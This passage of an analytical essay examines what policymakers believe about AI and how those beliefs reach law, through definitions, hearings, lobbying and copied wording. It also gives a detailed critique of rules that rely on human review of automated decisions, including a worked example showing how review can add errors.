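Without tests, researchers have to infer what policymakers believe from their words. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared definitions of AI using a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they concern how a machine thinks or how it behaves, and by whether they compare it with people or with an ideal standard, such as achieving a goal or following rules of logic. "Making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans" defines AI by human behaviour. A definition that describes systems acting on their environment to achieve specific goals is based on ideal behaviour.

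Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, mostly through professional mailing lists. In the first survey, 18 of the 98 researchers wrote a definition of AI, and 72% of these definitions used an ideal standard of thought or behaviour. In the second, 86 researchers chose among example definitions, and 65% preferred one with an ideal standard. The team then examined 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the definitions in the documents and 28% of those the researchers wrote. Fifteen documents (38%) contained recommendations about AI but did not define it.

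Krafft and colleagues worry that definitions based on human abilities direct attention to hypothetical future machines and away from software already in use, but they did not test this. The contrast has also become less sharp since 2020, because chatbots and other widely used products now perform many tasks that once required a person.

It is also doubtful that the documents represent policymakers' beliefs. Governments published some of them, but so did campaign groups and companies such as Microsoft. The human-behaviour example above comes from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, and the ideal-behaviour example comes from the European Commission, which is the reverse of what the averages suggest about researchers and policymakers. Writers may also compare AI with people because the comparison is easy to understand. Political scientists wrote the questionnaire that Jacobson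 and colleagues sent to state legislators, and it defines AI as systems that do things that "usually require human intelligence".

A stronger example of a gap is disagreement over which technologies count as AI. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, by Young, Katell and Krafft, focuses on a 2017 Seattle ordinance on surveillance technology. Krafft and colleagues recall from that research that city employees did not regard automated licence-plate readers, which turn images of number plates into text, as AI or machine learning. Nor did the employees count software that uses facial recognition to compare a photograph with police booking photos. When Krafft and colleagues asked the 98 AI researchers, 80% agreed at least somewhat that plate readers were based on AI, and 74% said the same of the photo software. Almost all (93%) counted Apple's assistant Siri, but only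 60% counted the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

If a law required these employees to list every AI system their city used, they might leave out two that the police use to identify people. This could happen even if they understood both products, since someone can know exactly how a plate reader works and still think of it as ordinary software, particularly once it is familiar. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that people stop calling a technology AI as soon as it works. Legislators can avoid the problem by naming the technologies or uses they mean to cover, without changing what anyone believes about AI.

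They can also borrow a definition, such as the one Krafft and colleagues recommended from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it includes plate readers. The European Parliament later aligned its definition in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, with the OECD's.

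### How members of the European Parliament spoke of bias

Before the Parliament settled its position on the AI Act, a special committee held 30 hearings on AI. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed 42 statements that members made at two of these hearings in autumn 2021, one on bias and one on data. Most were questions to expert witnesses. Chiappetta coded the statements by theme and examined how members used language to present their arguments.

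Several members gave accurate accounts of bias. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Social Democrat, said that it can come from unrepresentative data, but that racism and sexism can affect a system even when the data are representative. Pilar del Castillo Vera, of the centre-right, pointed out that a system may pass rigorous tests and still produce biased results in use. Elena Kountoura, of the Left, stressed that bias is hard to detect in an opaque system.

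Kosma Złotowski, a Conservative, asked whether a decision could be discriminatory if the AI system had used objective, well-structured data. Accurate data do not guarantee a fair result, although his question seems to assume they do. If a company has seldom promoted women, a model trained on accurate records of its promotions will learn to predict few promotions for women, and an employer who relies on its predictions will continue the pattern. But Złotowski was also making a political argument when he suggested that overriding such decisions could mean manipulating the technology to suit particular social or political views. Understanding machine learning cannot settle which differences between groups the law should forbid.

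Chiappetta concludes that members' understanding of AI was limited and that some saw it as sentient. The main evidence is that Gilles Lebreton, of the nationalist right, asked whether AI was now "capable of creating its own selection criteria" and might therefore have biases of artificial origin. Someone could ask this without believing AI is sentient, since machine learning models do derive their criteria from data, and Chiappetta accepts in the introduction that AI may generate biases itself. Chiappetta also describes AI systems as sets of instructions and algorithms as rules that people create, which is itself a folk theory that fits ordinary programming better than machine learning.

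A remark by the Social Democrat Adriana Maldonado López is better evidence of a misconception. Chiappetta paraphrases her as confident that AI systems could correct their own biases. A deployed model does not retrain itself, so somebody must decide to correct it. A regulator who expected bias to disappear by itself might see no need for repeated checks.

The committee's members also liked to compare data to fuel. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, another Social Democrat, said that "if AI algorithms are the engine, the data is the fuel". AI does need data, but training data also determine much of how a model behaves, whereas fuel doesn't change an engine's design. Someone who took the comparison literally might inspect the algorithm for bias but treat the data mainly as a matter of supply.

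Such remarks are weak evidence of what members privately believe. As Chiappetta acknowledges, parties influence which questions members ask and how they phrase them. Members may also ask naive questions to get a witness's answer on the record. The same problem applies to research on US Senate hearings.

Jacobson and colleagues give an example from Idaho, where legislators in 2019 debated a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents rejected this, the sponsor, Greg Chaney, said the main concern was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. The legislature removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias and passed the rest unanimously. Supporters changed their argument to win votes, and the transcript cannot show whether anyone changed their mind about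 the software. A leading advocate of the bill represented the bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts used such tools to release more people without bail.

### What media regulators think a recommender does

In interviews, officials can explain themselves more fully and to a smaller audience. *Algorithmic content recommendation* (Spurava and van Dalen, 2025) draws on 11 interviews with 14 media policy specialists from the five Nordic and three Baltic countries, held between April and June 2025. Seven of the specialists worked for media regulators, five worked for bodies that make media policy, and two had long experience in the field. The interviews lasted between 55 and 110 minutes, and the interviewers began by asking participants to define algorithmic content recommendation in their own terms.

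Most officials described recommenders as part of a platform's business, designed to hold users' attention because more time and interaction bring in more advertising revenue. Most also said that the software uses a person's past behaviour to predict what will attract them. This is accurate for platforms like X, and shows a much better understanding than most of Eslami's Facebook users had in 2015. The comparison somewhat favours the officials, because they work on media policy and were studied after another decade of news coverage.

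The participants said less about how the software selects content. Only two mentioned AI when they explained what recommendation meant to them. One defined an algorithm as an "exact list of instructions" for matching a user's profile with content, then added that such systems learn from data and keep changing. Both descriptions fit a system like X's, which combines a written formula with a trained model. Another participant named copyright protection as a benefit of recommendation algorithms, although detecting copied material is a different task from ranking posts.

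Participants disagreed more about the effects of recommenders. More than half thought recommenders had reduced the variety of what people see, and several spoke of filter bubbles or echo chambers. But one cited research suggesting that people now come across a wider range of views than when they subscribed to a single newspaper. Officials can agree on how a recommender works and still disagree about how it affects public debate, and for many rules its effects matter more.

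Several participants said that national and European regulators knew too little about these systems. One thought regulators now needed to understand hardware and software in a way the job had not traditionally required. The same person complained that platforms had not given regulators access to "the actual thing that's supposed to be regulated". On this view, officials are ignorant partly because companies withhold information, so training them in machine learning would only partly help.

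The participants probably knew more than most of their colleagues. Spurava and van Dalen looked for people with expertise or decision-making responsibility and sent them the questions in advance, so they had time to read up or consult someone. Six of the 20 people invited did not take part. Some of those who replied worried that they did not know enough, and the researchers told them the study required no specialised knowledge. Participants could also correct their transcripts, and the analysis used the corrected versions. The interviews are therefore a good record of the views officials are willing to stand by, but a poor test of what they know unprepared.

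### Officials, the public and the people who advise them

Officials' attitudes to AI resemble the public's. Hatz and colleagues cite polls in which most Americans favour regulating AI and concern consistently outweighs excitement. Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions from an earlier survey of the public and experts so that others could compare the answers, but their own analysis mainly compares the two political parties.

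Whether officials understand AI better than the public is unknown, because nobody has asked both groups the same factual questions about it. Guessing from officials' backgrounds is risky. In the Searchlight survey, college graduates and young people were more likely to know how AI systems learn to write. About two-thirds of the local officials in the surveys by Hatz and colleagues had a college degree, which should help them, but about 70% of those who gave their age were over 55. The British results give some reason to expect officials to do better than the public on simple questions, but they don't show that officials would do better on difficult ones.

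A test of elected members might also miss the people whose understanding matters most. Jacobson and colleagues let staff answer for a legislator, which makes their results harder to interpret but reflects how legislative offices work, since an aide may draft a bill that the member only presents. Legislators also take outside advice. When Jacobson and colleagues asked whom policymakers should listen to on the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties ranked academic researchers second on average out of seven groups. In Brussels, the special committee made bias a central topic, with its own hearing, only after expert witnesses raised it. A mistaken belief in a statute may therefore have come from an aide, a witness or a lobbyist, and a legislator with no theory of machine learning may vote for a sound rule that someone else wrote.

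## How a belief becomes a rule

A belief about AI can get into a law without any legislator deciding to put it there. It may come with the metaphor or definition that frames the problem, or with claims from witnesses and lobbyists. Drafters turn some of these beliefs into legal duties, and other legislatures may then copy the wording. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, so the links between them are the least certain part of the account.

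### Metaphors and definitions

Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review on AI metaphors. People have compared AI to a brain, a black box, a weapon, a slave and the new electricity. Maas argues that such comparisons influence what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which solutions policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts treat AI.

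Calling AI a product, for example, suggests that product safety law should cover it. Regulators have long experience with product safety, but Maas notes that this approach can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. It can also miss harms to fundamental rights that do not resemble consumer injuries.

What a court compares a chatbot to can affect whether its maker is liable for what it writes. Section 230, an American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if judges liken the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable if they think it creates its own content. Companies know that labels matter, and social media platforms have resisted the term "media companies" in favour of "technology companies".

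A metaphor's effect can be modest, however. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those given the virus metaphor gave more weight to policies modelled on public health, but most people in both groups still favoured law and order.

An analogy does not always reveal what its user believes. Advocates of AI regulation often propose institutions modelled on nuclear ones, such as an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, concludes that writers use the comparison for several purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being similar. Someone who calls for an atomic energy agency for AI may only want international inspectors and a name people recognise.

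Definitions can cause trouble even when they contain no metaphor. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for a law that regulates one thing as a proxy for another when the two no longer correspond. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above set thresholds. The thresholds were based on a far too static view of computing, since ordinary machines kept getting faster.

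The verbs in a statute matter too, according to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank. It criticises legislation in which AI tools "make" consequential decisions, because this wording hides the people who chose the data, set the threshold and acted on the result. The commentary recommends verbs such as "score" and "rank" for software, and "decide" only for people and institutions. But it notes that many state laws already specify who must test and monitor a system. In such a law, a human-like verb probably does little harm.

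### What witnesses told the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators accepted: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing the nation's values by building it.

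Some claims lost their qualifications between hearings. At the first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped future tools would help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without repeating Altman's caveat.

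It is harder to show that senators got their ideas from the industry. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA telling senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Both were probably repeating a cliché.

Blumenthal also told the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts wanted one. Leach attributes this to a belief that the technology is inevitable, but it could equally have been a political forecast. Blumenthal compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers, which sounds more like a reason to regulate than to give up.

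Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, at ten of sixteen, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21, which matches the paper's appendix. Eight of the 21 were from the technology industry alone by Leach's own labels, three combined industry with academia or research, and two had formerly worked in industry. The industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on who counts as industry. The larger figure includes critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

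The three ideas are expectations about AI's place in society, and someone who knows exactly how a language model works can hold all of them. The hearings are therefore better evidence of how claims circulate than of technical misconceptions among senators. Leach does not trace any of the claims into a bill. The paper itself claims that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy", a folk theory close to one of Lin's six misconceptions.

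### What gets a legislator's attention

Committees choose their witnesses, but much of the advice legislators receive is unsolicited. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who also worked on the survey of state legislators described earlier, tested which kinds of such advice get noticed. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices and randomly assigned six messages among them.

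Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group received only background on the think tank. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Within each group, some messages stressed economic and technological competition and others stressed ethics. The researchers then recorded which offices clicked the links and which registered for or attended a webinar.

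*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that engagement was 28% higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher with a story. These percentages are relative, so if 10% of the control offices had responded, the figures for expert information and stories would have been 12.8% and 13.4%. The researchers judged the two approaches equally effective, and the ethical and economic messages also did equally well. Offices responded more in states with better-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

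Schiff and Schiff measured clicks, which show interest, and did not test what anyone believed before or after reading, though they describe the stories as persuasive. The experiment shows that an advocate can get as much attention with a vivid case as with a technical briefing. A legislator who reads the Williams story learns of a real danger, but not how often the software makes such errors or whether the police could have caught this one.

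The advocates who compete for this attention are mostly specialists. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American AI policy, Schiff (2022) found that experts largely set the agenda and that the public had little influence on concrete solutions.

Such advice can also reach legislators through their colleagues. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills, with the members who received information about each bill chosen at random. According to the interview, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. One well-briefed member can therefore improve many votes, but a member who only seems well informed could spread a mistake in the same way.

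### Drafting, comments and copying

The wording of a bill depends on more than its drafters' beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim analyses more than 600 AI bills from American state legislatures between 2017 and 2025, and treats them as strategic texts shaped partly by procedure, party coalitions and uncertainty. A sponsor may choose a vague phrase over a more accurate one to keep a coalition together.

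In the United States, federal agencies write much of the detail of regulation. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and must consider them before issuing the final version. This gives companies a chance to supply technical claims, and some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control by submitting more complex material than officials can check.

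Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

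Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. A company can describe its own system without citing anything, and officials may have no other source of information about it. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them. Tran and colleagues could not measure how any of this affected regulators, partly because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules.

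Other research is mixed on whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. A false claim can therefore appear in an agency's published reasoning without affecting anyone's duties.

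Once wording exists, other governments can reuse it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares documents that advise schools on AI by counting the five-, eight- and ten-word phrases each pair shares. In one example, the same text appears in a TeachAI template and in the guidance from West Virginia and Utah. The counts cannot show who copied whom, although people publish templates for others to copy.

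These documents are guidance, and statutes would be stronger evidence. Still, copying can turn one drafter's belief into a rule in places where nobody holds that belief. If ten states adopted the same mistaken sentence, all ten flawed rules might come from a single misunderstanding. Copying also spreads sound wording, as when the European Parliament aligned its definition of AI with the OECD's.

### Interests, legal limits and compromise

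Weak AI rules may have little to do with what anyone believes about the technology. A company that would lose money under a strict rule has a reason to oppose it, however well legislators understand machine learning. The economist George Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, argues that the risk of industry control is greater for AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

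Those firms have invested in politics. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In early 2024 the team held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Companies' influence on which issues reach the agenda came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence on academic research in 10.

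Stigler's followers worried that established companies would seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts were more concerned about weak rules or no rules. They described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. An official who gave in to pressure to raise the threshold might have fully understood it.

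Companies and governments rarely use technical arguments to justify such outcomes. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 methods of influencing or evading regulation. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it amounts to red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach. A legislator who understands machine learning well could still accept all three. Delay can have the same effect as a weak rule, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that calls for more evidence are often a pretext for delay.

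Compromise can also weaken a rule whose supporters have their facts right. Jacobson and colleagues describe one such case, an Idaho bill on pretrial software that passed without its bias requirement. Party and money also seem to matter. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that younger, wealthier and more Democratic states were leading on AI legislation. Differences in knowledge could still play a part, because wealthier states may also have better staff.

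Sometimes legislators know what they want but lack the power to do it. An American state law making platforms liable for their users' posts would conflict with Section 230, however well the legislators understood recommender systems. Legislators may also pass a rule mainly to show concern, with no budget, penalties or intention to enforce it, and better technical knowledge would not fix that.

Another reason to doubt that misconceptions matter much is that legislators can often regulate outcomes without understanding mechanisms. They can forbid a bank to discriminate against women and leave its engineers to work out what that means for the lending software. Leach cites Nathan Schneider, who warns that industry gains undue influence when people believe that only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it, because companies then seem to be the only qualified advisers.

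However, legislators who regulate outcomes can do without technical knowledge only if the people who enforce the law have it. Someone still has to find out whether the bank's software discriminates, and an auditor with a mistaken idea of how it works may run the wrong test.

The claim that industry interests explain a rule also needs proof. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Most of their experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had reached that point in early 2024. Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule may match an industry's preferences without the industry having captured the regulator.

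Beliefs and interests can also jointly explain a vote, as when a lobbyist persuades a legislator of something false and the legislator votes for a weaker rule as a result. The false belief made a difference only if the legislator would have voted differently with better information, despite any pressure from employers or party leaders.

### Four questions for the cases

To blame a weak rule on a mistaken belief, one needs to answer yes to four questions:

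1. Is the belief documented among the rule's makers?
2. Is it false of the systems the rule covers?
3. Does the rule depend on it?
4. Did the rule fail for that reason?

The best evidence that a belief shaped a rule is something the rule's makers wrote or said, such as an explanatory note, a debate or an earlier draft. It is circular to infer a belief from a rule and then use the belief to explain the rule. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, argues that China's 2023 measures on generative AI set an unattainable standard of zero risk, and that policymakers did not realise how much this would discourage companies. Zhang cites the measures themselves but no statement by the people who drafted them, who may have foreseen the effect and accepted it. Zhang's wider complaint is that policymakers compare AI with an ideal world instead of with realistic alternatives, an error that someone who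 fully understood the technology could also make.

Whether a belief about machine learning is false depends on the system and the date. The belief that a system learns from its user, for instance, is truer of recommenders than of chatbots, so a single rule based on it could suit recommenders but not chatbots. A belief may also have been accurate when a legislature acted on it and become false later.

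One way to check whether a rule depends on a mistaken belief is to replace the belief with a correct one and see whether the rule still makes sense. For example, a statute might open by describing AI as software that thinks like a person, then require companies to measure and publish their AI systems' error rates. The description is doubtful, but the requirement would be just as useful without it.

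Showing that a rule failed because of the belief is the hardest part, since an agency with no inspectors will fail to enforce even a well-designed rule. Evidence that experts warned the drafters before the rule passed is useful. If the drafters understood the warning and kept the wording anyway, ignorance is a poor explanation for their choice. The mistake probably contributed to the failure if the drafters later corrected the wording and the rule then began to work, with the same budget and the same companies opposing it.

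American export controls on computers depended on thresholds that did not keep up with the technology. But Maas does not document what the officials believed, so the case does not show that a belief about technology led to the rule. The officials may have known that computers would get faster and chosen a fixed number because exporters and customs officers could check it.

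## The belief that a human supervisor will catch the errors

Many rules on automated decisions assume that a person who checks a system's output will catch its mistakes. This belief often appears in writing, in laws and in the documents that defend them, unlike the beliefs behind the American thresholds for computer exports. It is appealing because software is consistent and people can allow for unusual circumstances. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the researcher Johannes Walter as saying that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the system.

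The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank may breach it by letting software refuse loans without anyone looking at the applications, but may avoid a breach if its loan officers take a real part in each decision.

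Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

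Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, 16 months later than planned, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

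### Green's case against human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that describe how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. These include a Canadian directive that required a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and ten documents about American risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. One, a Washington State law, allows agencies to base important decisions on facial recognition only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions.

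Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many of the most controversial cases, because a person usually makes the final decision in courts and child welfare offices. They also give agencies a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the system recommends. Many of these laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know about the right and have the means to use it.

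Discretion helps only if officials can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Green cites many studies in which people missed problems because an automated system had raised no alarm, or followed its advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges have tended to make the opposite error, often detaining defendants whom a risk-assessment tool recommends releasing. Some studies also found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

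The evidence on judges is harder to interpret than the evidence on police. A facial recognition match is either right or wrong, but a risk score leaves out things that a judge has to consider, so a judge who departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake. These other considerations are a less convincing explanation for the racial difference.

None of the policies that call for "meaningful" review defines the word. Green found that they generally call for reviewers to have the power to override the system, to understand how it works, and to weigh all the relevant information themselves. Most officials in high-stakes settings already have the power to override. In some experiments, explanations of a system's output led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

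Agencies usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

Human review sometimes works. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many errors by a tool that scores reports of neglect. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, reports that drivers have intervened when their autonomous cars were heading for danger. In both cases the reviewer may have had information that the software lacked or had misread, such as a family's history or the view through the windscreen. Green relies on studies published before 2022, some of them with laypeople, and does not count how many found that review worked and how many found that it failed. These studies are enough to show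 that legislators cannot assume review will work, but not that it will always fail.

Green also objects that a promise of human review can persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was concerned about errors and bias in COMPAS but let judges consult the tool in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the tool cannot improve sentencing if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

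A reviewer also gives an agency someone to blame. In Detroit, facial recognition software falsely identified Robert Williams, whose story Schiff and Schiff sent to state legislators. The software's suppliers blamed the officers who used it. The police chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer and said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put such an inaccurate system into use.

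### How review can add errors

A conscientious reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a benefits agency's software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer goes through them all, corrects 30 of the errors, and wrongly overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions, leaving 115 cases wrong.

Errors after review = 100 − 30 + 45 = 115

The agency would have made fewer mistakes if nobody had checked. Yet the reviewer has some skill, being six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision (30%) as a correct one (5%). That is not enough, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Review reduces the number of errors only if

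share of errors corrected ÷ share of correct decisions overturned > number of correct decisions ÷ number of errors

In this example, the left ratio is 6 and the right ratio is 9. The reviewer would have to correct more than 45 of the 100 errors, or wrongly overturn fewer than 30 correct decisions. The table shows the effect of changing one variable at a time.

| Change | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
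|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Reviewer corrects 50% of errors | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Reviewer overturns only 2% of correct decisions | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| Software is worse | 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| Software is better | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| Reviewer sees only 200 doubtful cases, which contain 60 of the errors | 100 | 18 | 7 | 89 |

The same reviewer reduces errors when the software is poor but triples them when it is good. An agency that upgrades its software may therefore need to change its review process. Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases helps even though the reviewer is no more skilled, because those cases contain a higher proportion of errors.

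An agency can test whether review reduces errors by investigating a sample of the decisions that reviewers overturned. For yes-or-no decisions, it does if more than half of the overturned decisions were wrong. In the original example, only 30 of the 75 overturned decisions (40%) were wrong. But some errors matter more than others. If each correction restored a family's income and each new mistake was a small overpayment, the agency might reasonably keep the reviewer.

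### Recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would prevent an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up sets of numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The team used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

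In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. They were paid according to how well one of their choices had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third saw recommendations from a fair model, and a third saw recommendations from a generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

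The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women over men. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, while the generic system led to discrimination against both women and Italians.

But nobody followed the systems closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The warning in Article 14 covers only excessive reliance, so it would not have helped these professionals when they ignored good advice. The generic system still changed which applicants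 they favoured.

The experiment greatly simplified hiring and lending. The professionals saw six characteristics for each applicant, with no CV or conversation, and adding up numbers is not much like most jobs. They also made the choices themselves with a recommendation on the screen, and an official who checks decisions that software has already made may behave differently.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants discussed how they made such decisions at work. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system. They also complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well, which makes it hard to improve. Practice may not be enough, though. In an experiment described in the Parliament Magazine article, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds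 with the algorithm and an explanation of how it worked.

In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre drew the lesson for the AI Act that human oversight alone could not prevent discrimination and might even perpetuate it. It recommended that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and give staff data on their own performance. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment in Denmark, say that few studies have yet empirically compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted decisions.

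### Designing the review

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from badly designed procedures. Lin cites two randomised trials in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. In the first, published in 2024, GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

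The second trial, published in 2026, used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors who worked this way scored between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the procedure, since the model was the same.

The trials show that procedure matters, but they don't show that doctors made the AI safer. If GPT-4's 16-point lead in the first trial carried over to the second, GPT-4 would have scored about 91% alone, more than the doctors who worked with it. The doctors were also using the AI to improve their own diagnoses, whereas laws on human review usually rely on a person to improve the AI's decisions.

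Green had already called a similar procedure promising. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm if they had to record a preliminary judgement before seeing its suggestion. A reviewer who has already reached a view can compare it with the algorithm's suggestion. But an agency that bought software to save time would still have to pay someone to work through every case.

Green's main proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, is to move the burden of proof to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the use is appropriate. Green would ban some uses however accurate the software, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how well the algorithm has performed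 in tests. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions with little supervision. If the algorithm was unreliable and the decision required a lot of discretion, people would decide without it. In cases between these two, people would decide by default, and the agency could introduce an algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

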